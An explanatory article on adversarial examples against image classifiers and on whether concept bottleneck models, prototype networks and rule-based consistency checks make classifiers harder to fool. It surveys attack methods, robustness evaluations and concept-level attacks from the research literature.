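# Are image classifiers built on human-interpretable concepts harder to fool?

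## Fooling a classifier, and what makes one interpretable

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "black-billed cuckoo". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. They do well on ordinary pictures, but someone who knows a network's inner workings can usually make it mislabel a picture by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. Pictures deliberately altered in this way are called adversarial examples. It is also hard to tell what a neural network bases its decisions on, so some researchers build classifiers that work through features people can name, such as fur, whiskers or a curved beak. One hope is that these classifiers will also be harder to fool, because they can reach the label "cat" only through features like fur and whiskers,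 rather than through any pattern in the pixels.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition and produces one score per class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the scores are 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%, and the network labels the picture "cat".

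Training uses a measure of how wrong the network's output is, called the loss. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and very large when the probability is close to zero. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each of the network's internal weights were increased slightly. Training changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times.

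An attacker can use the same calculus to change the picture while keeping the weights fixed. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum essay, explains that the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which pixels to make slightly lighter or darker to increase the loss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this works on deep networks and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a label they had chosen, and found a barely visible one for every picture and network they tried. In one demonstration, such changes made a network label every photograph in a random selection "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. Handwritten digits with so much random noise that a person could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, while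 crafted changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Attacks on machine learning began before people noticed the problem in deep image networks in 2013 and 2014. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, already used gradients to fool classifiers.

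*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes matter that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every shift pushes the sum the same way, and it moves by ε times n times the average size of a weight. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a common input size, an ε of 0.007 moves the sum by about a thousand times the average size of a weight, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. The argument doesn't require a deep network. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99% under the attack, at a much larger ε of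 0.25 that still left the digits legible.

### The attack as a constrained problem

Researchers now mostly state the attack as two conditions, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, do. Given a picture x with a known correct label, the attacker wants a change δ such that

- the classifier's label for x + δ differs from the correct label of x, and
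- no entry of δ is larger than ε in either direction.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean length of δ, which permits larger changes to fewer pixels. Both limits are rough substitutes for requiring that a person not notice the change. Robustness figures for different budgets are not comparable.

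The first condition is awkward to work with directly, because a label stays put and then flips, and so gives the attacker no slope to follow. The usual way round this is to make the loss as large as possible within the budget and then check whether the label has changed. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. (The method climbs the loss. The "descent" in the name is descent on its negative.) It runs as follows:

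1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, or out of the valid range for a pixel, set it back to the nearest permitted value.
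5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds. If the label at the end is still correct, try again from another random start.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, L for the loss, θ for the weights and y for the correct label, one round is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, then stops because the budget is used up. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the whole budget in a single step. This takes less computation but makes the attack weaker, since the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss a few steps away.

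All this assumes the attacker has the network's weights. An attacker without them can often craft the picture on a similar network and use it against the target, because separately trained networks tend to share some adversarial examples.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Ideally, a classifier's robust accuracy would be the share of test pictures for which no successful δ exists within the budget. Nobody can check this by trying every δ, because even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture could take only the 17 whole-number positions that a budget of 8 permits, there would be 17 to the power of 3,072 candidates. Researchers instead report the share of pictures on which every attack they ran failed. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that picture, but a failed one doesn't prove that it can't, since a better attack might work. The reported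 share is therefore an upper bound on the ideal one.

The bound can be loose. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. At a budget of 8, it scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later lowered that to about 44%. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks and counts a picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds. On 49 published defences, it gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases, including one defence that fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

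A network can withstand an attack without being robust. If the probability on the correct class is extremely close to one, the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant causes this without changing any of its labels. On one such network, Croce and Hein measured nearly 80% robust accuracy with an attack on the usual loss, but about 40% with the full set of attacks. An apparent gap in robustness between two kinds of classifier may therefore only mean that the attack was poorly suited to one of them.

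The best-tested defence is adversarial training. In each round of training, the computer attacks the current batch of pictures, pairs the attacked versions with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as finding the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss any permitted δ can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the one-step attack in training to cut a digit classifier's error on attacked pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way had no resistance to projected gradient descent, so training has to use a stronger attack. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training multiplies the computing time and needs larger networks. It also lowered one network design's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2%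 to 87.3%.

Classifiers also make mistakes on images other than slightly altered photographs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced pictures that mean nothing to people, some of them like television static, which networks labelled as a lion or another familiar object with 99.99% confidence. An attacker can also print a sticker that fools a classifier, a method that *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) credits to Brown and colleagues. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), report that an attacker can 3D-print an object that gets the wrong label from many angles. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that standard models mislabelled up to 87.5% of pictures when the experimenters chose the most misleading background for each object.

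### What makes a classifier interpretable

The most literal way to make a classifier use human concepts is to build a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts scores for a list of named concepts from the picture and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, write this classifier as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the bank of concept detectors, with one output per concept, and h is the class head. An opaque classifier fits the same formula, but nothing in its training requires the outputs of g to mean anything to a person.

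Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present form. Their main example for photographs was a set of 11,788 pictures of birds from 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They took an ordinary network, resized one layer to hold one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match its concept. A single linear layer then turned the concept scores into a species. A user can read the scores, correct one that is plainly wrong, and see whether the label changes. Koh and colleagues assigned the concept labels by species rather than by picture, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them.

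The two parts can be trained in several ways. In sequential training, g first learns from the concept labels alone, and h then learns to predict the class from g's scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the class loss plus λ times the concept loss, so λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary opaque network, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. On the birds, the sequential model got 24.3% of species wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and an opaque network 17.5%. However, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that joint training lets concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts mean, which is known as leakage. A third option is to train h on the true concept labels instead of predicted ones. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck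 Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to lower accuracy, since at test time h receives noisier scores than it learned from.

Prototype-based classifiers use examples instead of the words a bottleneck model uses. During training, the network learns a set of typical cases, called prototypes, often tied to patches of real training pictures, such as one bird's bill or one cat's ear. Given a new picture, it measures how close each region is to each prototype, converts closeness into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores for each class. The explanation takes the form "cuckoo, because this part resembles that bill". Nobody has to label concepts by hand, but the network measures closeness between its own internal features, so two patches it rates as close may not look alike to a person.

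The last approach applies an explanation method to an opaque network after training. Some methods produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. Others fit a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a named concept from the network's internal activity. When Koh and colleagues fitted probes to an opaque bird classifier, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. These methods do not change the network, so any picture that fooled it before will still fool it. Such explanations can make a classifier harder to fool only if somebody uses them to find a fault and then changes the classifier.

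### Two claims about robustness

The idea that interpretable classifiers resist attack has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that classifiers built on human-interpretable concepts are harder to fool than opaque ones. This means that an interpretable classifier has higher robust accuracy than an opaque one on the same test pictures, at the same attack budget, under attacks equally well suited to both. Rasheed and colleagues hypothesize roughly this for concept bottleneck models. The claim needs some restriction on the concepts. Koh and colleagues, who tested their models on birds with swapped backgrounds, did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

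The strong claim is that such classifiers fail only on inputs where a human could also fail. It involves no comparison with an opaque classifier and no limit on how much an input may be changed, so static labelled "lion" counts against it as much as a misclassified photograph with subtle alterations does. It also allows the classifier to succeed where people fail. How strong the claim is depends on what "could also fail" means, since a person with half a second to look will make mistakes that they would not make with a minute. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* sets a similar standard for any robust classifier: a change that alters its output should also make a human classify the picture differently.

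The weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false. Suppose that, under attack, an opaque classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test photographs right and an interpretable one gets 500 right. The weak claim then holds by a wide margin, but the strong claim is false if even one of the interpretable classifier's 500 errors is on a sharp picture of a cat that nobody would mistake for anything else.

The strong claim can also be true when the weak claim is false. Suppose 100 of the photographs are so blurred that people disagree about them, and the interpretable classifier fails under attack on those 100 and on no other input that a person would get right. The strong claim then holds. Now suppose that an opaque classifier, after extensive adversarial training, fails on only 40 of the photographs, all of them sharp. Its robust accuracy is 96%, compared with 90% for the interpretable classifier,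 so the weak claim is false.

The second case is so far only a logical possibility. Salvatore and colleagues note that opaque networks remain far less robust than human vision, so a classifier that failed only where people could fail would almost certainly be more robust than opaque networks. A single clear counterexample refutes the strong claim, but testing the weak claim requires a fair comparison over many pictures, with attacks strong enough to make both upper bounds tight.

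## The view that human concepts protect a classifier

### More features to fake

An ordinary classifier outputs only a label, so an attacker has only the label to change. In his forum post *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses a slightly altered photograph of a pig that a network labels "airliner". He considers requiring the network to also report whether the picture shows wings and whether it shows fur. Correct reports would contradict the label, because the altered picture still shows a furry animal without wings. To avoid that contradiction, the attacker would have to find a small change to the pixels that also makes the network report wings and no fur. Armstrong hopes that each extra feature makes this harder, although a commenter replied that the network may already find wings and no fur on the altered pig.

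In Armstrong's example, the wings and fur are extra outputs alongside the label. In a concept bottleneck model, the label depends on the concept scores alone, so an attacker can change the label only by changing those scores.

Armstrong's other example comes from *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Cheshire cat vanishes and leaves its grin behind. His model has three quantities: C, whether there is a cat; L, how many legs the cat has; and G, whether the cat is grinning. In the real world they obey two rules:

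- if C is false, then L = 0
- if C is false, then G is false.

A network with a separate output for each quantity need not follow these rules, so some input may trigger "grin" and "no cat" together. That combination is impossible, so at least one output must be wrong. Anyone can see this without knowing the correct label or having the original picture. If a classifier labels a pig "airliner" with 99% confidence, the output alone does not reveal the error.

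The check doesn't show which output is wrong, and it misses errors that are consistent with each other, such as "airliner, wings, no fur" for the pig. The rules also have to suit the pictures. Armstrong notes that people easily imagine dragons, or the jackal-headed god Anubis, by combining features that never occur together in nature. A rule against jackal heads on human bodies would reject a correct description of a painting of Anubis. Armstrong is hopeful only about categories as distinct as pigs and airliners, and expects trouble with vaguer ones such as "human happiness".

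### How much harder five detectors might be

A simple calculation shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose a classifier has five concept detectors, and an attack fools each one on half of the pictures. If the detectors fail independently, the attack fools all five on (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 of the pictures, or about 3%. With ten detectors, the share drops to about 0.1%.

Independence here means that the fur detector's failure on a picture doesn't change the probability that the whisker detector fails on it too. If the five always fail together, the attack fools all of them on half the pictures, and four of the detectors add no protection. Independence is a strong assumption because the detectors in a bottleneck model usually share most of their weights, as the 112 in the bird model of Koh and colleagues do. The calculation also assumes that the label stays correct unless all five fail. If the class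 head used a majority vote, three failures would be enough to change the label, and independent detectors that each fail half the time would produce a wrong majority half the time. If each failed 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong on about 6% of pictures, which is still better than the 20% for a single detector.

An attacker has to find one change δ that fools every detector at once. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, analysed a version of this problem for networks that perform several tasks on one picture, such as estimating depth and marking which pixels belong to the road. They define vulnerability as the largest change in the loss that a permitted δ can cause, averaged over pictures. When δ must be very small, vulnerability is proportional to the average length of the loss gradient. With M tasks, the loss is the average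 of M losses, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. If those gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their average is about 1/√M times as long as one of them.

For five tasks, vulnerability falls to about 45% of its single-task value. Related tasks cancel less. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the formula of Mao and colleagues reduces to

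√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M ).

When the correlation between task gradients is ρ = 0.5, training on five tasks reduces vulnerability only to 77% of its single-task level, and adding more tasks can't reduce it below 71%. Even with unrelated gradients, vulnerability falls much more slowly than it would if each new detector halved the risk. In experiments with up to 11 tasks, training on extra tasks did help, including when the attacker targeted only one of them.

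That result did not hold up well in wider tests. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) evaluated 935 combinations of tasks. They confirmed the benefit when the budget limited the Euclidean length of δ. Under the more common limit on the change to each pixel, extra tasks did not reliably help. With two larger network designs, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task. They concluded that the vulnerability of each added task matters more than the number of tasks. By the same reasoning, a fur detector that is easy to fool may add no protection, however many other detectors the classifier has.

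### The filtering argument

Rasheed and colleagues give a different reason to expect protection. A photograph contains a great deal that has no bearing on its class, such as lighting, background and noise. If the concept detectors pass on only the concepts, they argue, changes to everything else have no route to the label. They measure vulnerability as the length of the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels, ‖∇ₓf(x)‖. For a bottleneck model, f(x) = h(g(x)), and the chain rule of calculus gives

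∇ₓh(g(x)) = (∇ₓg(x)) (∇꜀h(c)), where c = g(x).

The first factor is how fast each concept score changes as each pixel changes, and the second is how fast the output changes as each concept score changes. Suppose the fur score rises by 3 for each unit of some change to the picture, and the cat output rises by 0.5 for each unit of the fur score. Each unit of the change then raises the cat output by 1.5 through the fur score. The full gradient is the sum of these contributions over all the concepts.

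The argument then needs this product to be smaller than the gradient of an opaque network:

‖∇ₓh(g(x))‖ < ‖∇ₓf_opaque(x)‖.

Rasheed and colleagues write that the bottleneck's gradient "is expected to be smaller" because g discards irrelevant variation, and then treat the expectation as established. The chain rule does not show that it is smaller, because an opaque network also splits into g and h. The rule applies to both models in the same way and does not limit either factor in either model.

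Discarding information does not by itself make a gradient small. A detector that reports only whether one particular pixel is brighter than 100 ignores nearly everything in the picture, yet changing that pixel from 100 to 101 flips its answer. Filtering removes some of the directions in which an attacker could change the picture, but the output may still rise steeply in the directions that remain. Rasheed and colleagues also correctly point out that the concepts cannot carry more information about the class than the picture does, but this is equally true of every layer in an opaque network.

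There is evidence that training on concepts filters out some irrelevant variation. Koh and colleagues pasted cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared against one kind of background during training, and they shuffled the pairings for the test. The opaque network then got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as black wings, so a bottleneck model learns it against many backgrounds and relies less on any one of them. However, they did not choose the test backgrounds to exploit a particular network. An attacker searches for whatever the detectors have failed to filter out, and when Rasheed and colleagues ran such attacks, bottleneck models did better only under some conditions.

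### Rules that expose impossible answers

A classifier with named concepts allows a further defence, because people know rules that connect the concepts to the classes. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, illustrate this with stop signs:

- anything red and octagonal is a stop sign
- anything not octagonal is not a stop sign.

Suppose an attacker alters a rectangular speed-limit sign so that a network labels it "stop sign". If the octagon detector correctly finds no octagon, the two outputs break the second rule, and a consistency check can flag the picture. The check can also catch a network that still labels an altered stop sign correctly but no longer detects its octagonal shape, an error that a test of labels alone would miss. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose searching for such violations and training networks on them, but they have not yet tested whether this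 improves robustness.

Networks output probabilities rather than plain yes-or-no answers, so a check needs a numerical version of each rule. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, turn "every cat is an animal" into the penalty

p(cat) × (1 − p(animal)).

Under the rule that every cat is an animal, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "animal" 0.2 receives a penalty of 0.72. If it gives "animal" 0.95 instead, the penalty is 0.045. Melacci and colleagues' classifier adds up the penalties for all its rules and refuses to answer when the total exceeds a threshold. The drawback is that the threshold, as they set it, also rejects about 10% of ordinary validation pictures. An attacker who knows the rules can search for a picture that satisfies them and still gets the wrong label. Melacci and colleagues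 found that such an attacker could get past the check, but needed to change the picture more.

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) built a system that tries to correct the label instead of rejecting the picture. A main network classifies a road sign, while separate detectors look for colours, shapes and contents. The system gives each possible label points for matching the main network's answer and for every rule it satisfies, given what the detectors found. Softmax then turns the points into probabilities.

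Suppose an attack makes the main network label a speed-limit sign "stop sign", and agreement with that network is worth 2 points. The octagon detector finds no octagon, and the rule that stop signs are octagonal is worth 1.5 points. "Stop sign" gets 2 points and "not a stop sign" gets 1.5, so the pipeline gives "stop sign" a probability of 62% and still chooses the wrong label. If a second detector finds no word "STOP", and its rule is also worth 1.5 points, "not a stop sign" rises to 3 points. The probability of "stop sign" drops to 27%, and the pipeline overrules the main network. The real system learns its weights from data.

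Gürel and colleagues also prove a guarantee that resembles the five-detector calculation. They consider a simplified case in which the main network is right on every ordinary picture and wrong on every attacked one. The system has n detectors whose findings can establish the class and n whose findings can rule it out. Each detector gives its evidence with probability p when it should and q when it should not, whether or not there is an attack. The system's accuracy is then at least

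1 − exp(−2n(p − q)²).

With p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and n = 5, that is about 97%. The proof assumes that the detectors err independently, given the true class and whether there is an attack. It also assumes that p stays above q under attack.

In tests by Gürel and colleagues, physical attacks on stop signs reduced the main network's accuracy from 100% to 5%, and the full pipeline restored it to 87.5%. On road signs of 12 types, when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8, the pipeline raised accuracy from 43% to 72%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 99.4% to 98.3%. However, the attackers who had access to a network's weights targeted only the main network. The detectors therefore faced pictures crafted to fool a different network, which made them much more likely to still be right when the main network was wrong. Gürel and colleagues also attacked a copy trained to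 imitate the whole pipeline, but that is weaker than attacking the detectors directly.

Rules can also correct a few wrong concepts if the classes differ in enough of them. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, give the example of a no-entry sign, described as red, circular and marked with a slash. If an attack changes "red" to "blue", the new description may match no known sign, but it is still closest to the no-entry sign. Their method counts such descriptions towards the nearest class. It can tolerate one wrong attribute if every two classes differ in at least three, and two if they differ in at least five. An attacker who changes more attributes than that can still push the description towards a different class.

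### Correcting a concept by hand

A user can also correct a wrongly detected concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a detector that reports dots in a picture of unmarked skin. The user resets that concept to "absent", and the label updates. A user who saw "wings: present" beside a photograph of a pig could do the same.

Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, with a model that grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. When they replaced two predicted concepts with the values recorded by radiologists, the model's typical error fell from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On the bird images, they corrected related concepts together, such as all those describing wing colour, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. They assumed that the person correcting the concepts made no mistakes.

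Correcting concept scores also helps newer models. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the scores of concepts known to be present improved accuracy on the bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. This fixed 61% of the errors but made 10% of the correct answers wrong. Corrections work only if the class head uses each score as a measure of the concept it is named for. Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model with too little weight on the concepts, and supplying the true concept values slightly increased its error. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that in models trained to limit leakage, accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts corrected.

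The mistakes corrected in these experiments were ordinary ones, not ones crafted by an attacker. To counter an attack by hand, someone would also have to check the concept list before the system acts on the label, which is realistic for an X-ray but not for a car approaching a road sign.

### If the detectors erred only as people do

Chen and Zhao prove a limit on how much an attack can shift a classifier's class probabilities, based on how much it can shift the attributes the concept detectors report. Their class head combines the probabilities of the attributes with the probability of each class given those attributes. If the attributes are independent given the picture, an attack can shift the class probabilities by no more than the sum of the shifts it can cause in the separate attributes. For example, if there are three attributes and no permitted change can shift any of their probabilities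 by more than 0.05, the class probabilities can shift by at most 0.15. Chen and Zhao contrast this with the linear class heads of ordinary bottleneck models, which can reduce the whole model's robustness.

The strong claim needs more than small shifts, but it follows from two conditions. First, for every picture, the detectors produce only a list of concepts that a person could also have produced from that picture. Second, for any such list, the class head gives only a label that a person could infer from it. If both conditions hold, a person could have reached any label the classifier gives by the same two steps, so whenever the classifier is wrong, a person could have been wrong too.

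The condition on the detectors has to apply to the whole list of concepts together, not just to each one separately. A person might miss a pig's fur in one poor photograph and mistake its ears for wings in another, without ever making both mistakes about the same picture. A classifier that made both mistakes about one picture could still call the pig an airliner when no person would.

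## The view that concept detectors can be fooled too

### A small push on many features

Armstrong hoped that having to fake wings and fur as well as a label would make an attacker's job harder. In the discussion under *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins*, the commenter who doubted this described a possible attack. Suppose that changing one internal feature by an amount d takes d² units of effort. With 100 units, an attacker can change one feature by 10, or a hundred features by 1 each. If the network then adds the features up, changing one feature moves the total by 10, while changing a hundred moves it by 100, so the attacker does better by changing many features slightly. The commenter expected features close to the output, such as fur and wings, to end up almost as wrong as the label, and expected edges and dots, which a network detects early on, to be harder to fake.

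Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, studied how attacks aimed only at the label affect nameable attributes, such as "blue head". They altered photographs of birds, other animals and objects to fool an ordinary network, then passed the network's internal features to a second model, which predicts attributes and picks the class whose known attributes match best. This model predicted a red belly and a blue head for an unaltered photograph of a painted bunting, but a white belly and a white head for the altered version, which it labelled a herring gull.

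For most of the mislabelled pictures, the predicted attributes were closer to those of the wrong class than to those of the right one. This partly follows from how the model works, since it picks the class that best matches the predicted attributes. The more informative result is that the attributes changed at all, because the attacker had targeted only the label. On the animal pictures, the label could change without the attributes moving the full distance from the right class to the wrong one.

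Two other results from the same study favor concepts. On birds, the attribute model kept more of its accuracy under attack than the network did, although the attack was aimed only at the network. Gulshad and colleagues also ran a separately trained object detector on the altered pictures. It could usually locate the attributes that the two classes shared, such as a long tail, but not the false ones, such as a spotted wing. A second set of detectors can therefore expose the errors of the first, at least when the attacker doesn't target both.

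### What ten detectors cost an attacker

A toy model shows how much harder it is to fool several detectors with one change. Take a fur detector that multiplies each of 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. The weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and their average size is 0.001. An attacker who wants to hide the fur moves every pixel value by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score. The total shift is

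(8/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

If the attacker instead raised or lowered each pixel value at random, the typical shift would be 8/255 times the square root of 150,528 times the standard deviation of the weights (about 0.00125). That is about 0.015, roughly 300 times smaller than the worst case.

If the detector converts its score s into a probability with the usual formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a score of 3 means a 95% probability of fur. The worst-case change lowers the score to −1.7 and the probability to 15%.

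Now let there be k detectors with independently drawn weights, all of which the attacker wants to fool with the same change. At any one pixel, lightening may lower the fur score but raise the whisker score. The attacker's best compromise is to add up the k weights at that pixel, reversing the sign for any detector whose score should rise, and to follow the sign of the sum. Independent weights partly cancel, so the sum is typically only √k times as large as a single weight. Over the whole picture, the shifts of all the detectors therefore add up to 4.7 × √k. Each detector gets an equal share:

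4.7 × √k / k = 4.7 / √k.

No other change within the budget can shift all the detectors further at once, because following the sign of the sum already gives the largest possible total shift. With ten detectors, each score shifts by about 1.5, which is still a hundred times the effect of random changes. This would lower a detector's score from 1 to −0.5, and its probability from 73% to 38%. A detector with a score of 3 would still give 82%. To shift all ten as far as one alone, the attacker needs √10 times the budget, or about 25/255. A hundred detectors would require ten times the original budget.

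So attacks do get harder as concepts are added, but slowly. The square root matches both the commenter's rule about effort and the factor that Mao and colleagues derived for networks with several unrelated tasks. Detectors that failed independently would give far stronger protection. The detectors in the toy model have independent weights, but they still fail together because the attacker chooses a single change that works against all of them.

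Real detectors also share most of their weights. If every pair of weights has a correlation of 0.5 after the sign reversals, the shift for ten detectors rises from 1.5 to 3.5. The correlation depends on which combination of errors the attacker wants. Detectors for fur and whiskers probably rely on many of the same internal features, so hiding both should take a smaller change to the image than hiding the fur and keeping the whiskers. An attacker would therefore find it easiest to produce a list of concepts that plausibly occur together, which is also the kind of list that passes a consistency check.

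### Changing the concepts and keeping the class

The toy detectors are linear and untrained, but Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked trained bottleneck models in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. Their attacker tries to change the concepts while keeping the class the same, which reverses the usual goal. In their example, the bone-spur score for a knee X-ray jumps although the arthritis grade does not change. A doctor who trusted the concepts might then treat a problem that the patient doesn't have.

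The method resembles projected gradient descent. At each step, the attack moves every pixel value slightly to increase a weighted sum of two terms. One rewards the desired change in the concept scores, and the other rewards a high score for the original class. Sinha and colleagues used it in three ways:

- Erasure removes a concept that the model had detected, by pushing its score below 0.5.
- Introduction adds concepts that the model had not detected.
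- Confounding does both at once.

They tried the attacks on handwritten digits, bird photographs and knee X-rays, starting with 500 random test pictures of each. They skipped pictures that the model already mislabelled or whose concepts it predicted poorly (at least 40% wrong, for the digits and birds). On the birds, erasure succeeded for 66% of the targeted concepts when the detectors and the class head were trained jointly, and for 56% when they were trained sequentially. Without the term for the concept scores, the same procedure erased only 1%, so the erasures depended on targeting the concepts, not just on disturbing the picture.

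In the bird pictures, the introduction attack left over 90% of the original concepts in place and added about a third as many new ones. For confounding, Sinha and colleagues measured the overlap between the concept lists before and after the attack by dividing the number of concepts on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.20 in the jointly trained model. If a picture had 30 concepts before and 30 after, only 10 would be on both lists.

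These attacks could change each pixel value of a bird photograph by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit, equal to 51/255, is more than six times the common limit of 8/255. Doubling the 0.2 limit raised the erasure rate for the joint model to 99%, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes start to become visible. Their results show that trained concept detectors can be fooled, but not how often this would happen with a limit of 8/255.

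Sinha and colleagues expected joint training to do worse, since detectors that learn alongside the class head are more likely to pick up accidental correlations with the class. Their defence is adversarial training aimed at the concepts, with the class head frozen for the first half of training. This reduced successful erasures on birds to 23%, but the model got the species wrong 28% of the time, compared with 21% on the same schedule without attacked pictures. The protection came from training on attacks, which also works for opaque networks.

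These attacks leave the label unchanged, so they don't lower robust accuracy, but they weaken defences that rely on the concept list, such as rules that flag impossible combinations and people who correct concepts by hand. If the attacker can rewrite much of the list, a doctor may "correct" the wrong entry. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that a bottleneck moves a classifier's sensitivity elsewhere without removing it.

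### Scores that carry more than their names

If a model keeps its label while most of its concept list changes, it cannot be deriving the label from that list alone. The class head receives a numerical score for each concept, such as 0.96 for fur, rather than a yes or no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how this allows leakage. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so knowing that an animal has both does not show which it is. But the detectors might give cats a slightly higher score for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse. The class head can then separate cats from dogs by checking which score is larger.

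In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that this can happen even if the detectors never learn anything about the class. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained two detectors, for "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. With the true concept values, it would have had 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, but with the scores it reached 69%. This was possible because a detector's score depends on how much a digit looks like a 4, for example, which varies with the digit's shape.

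Joint training makes the problem worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and set the class by whether at least two were positive. They gave the model concepts for only two of the numbers. A network that received the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

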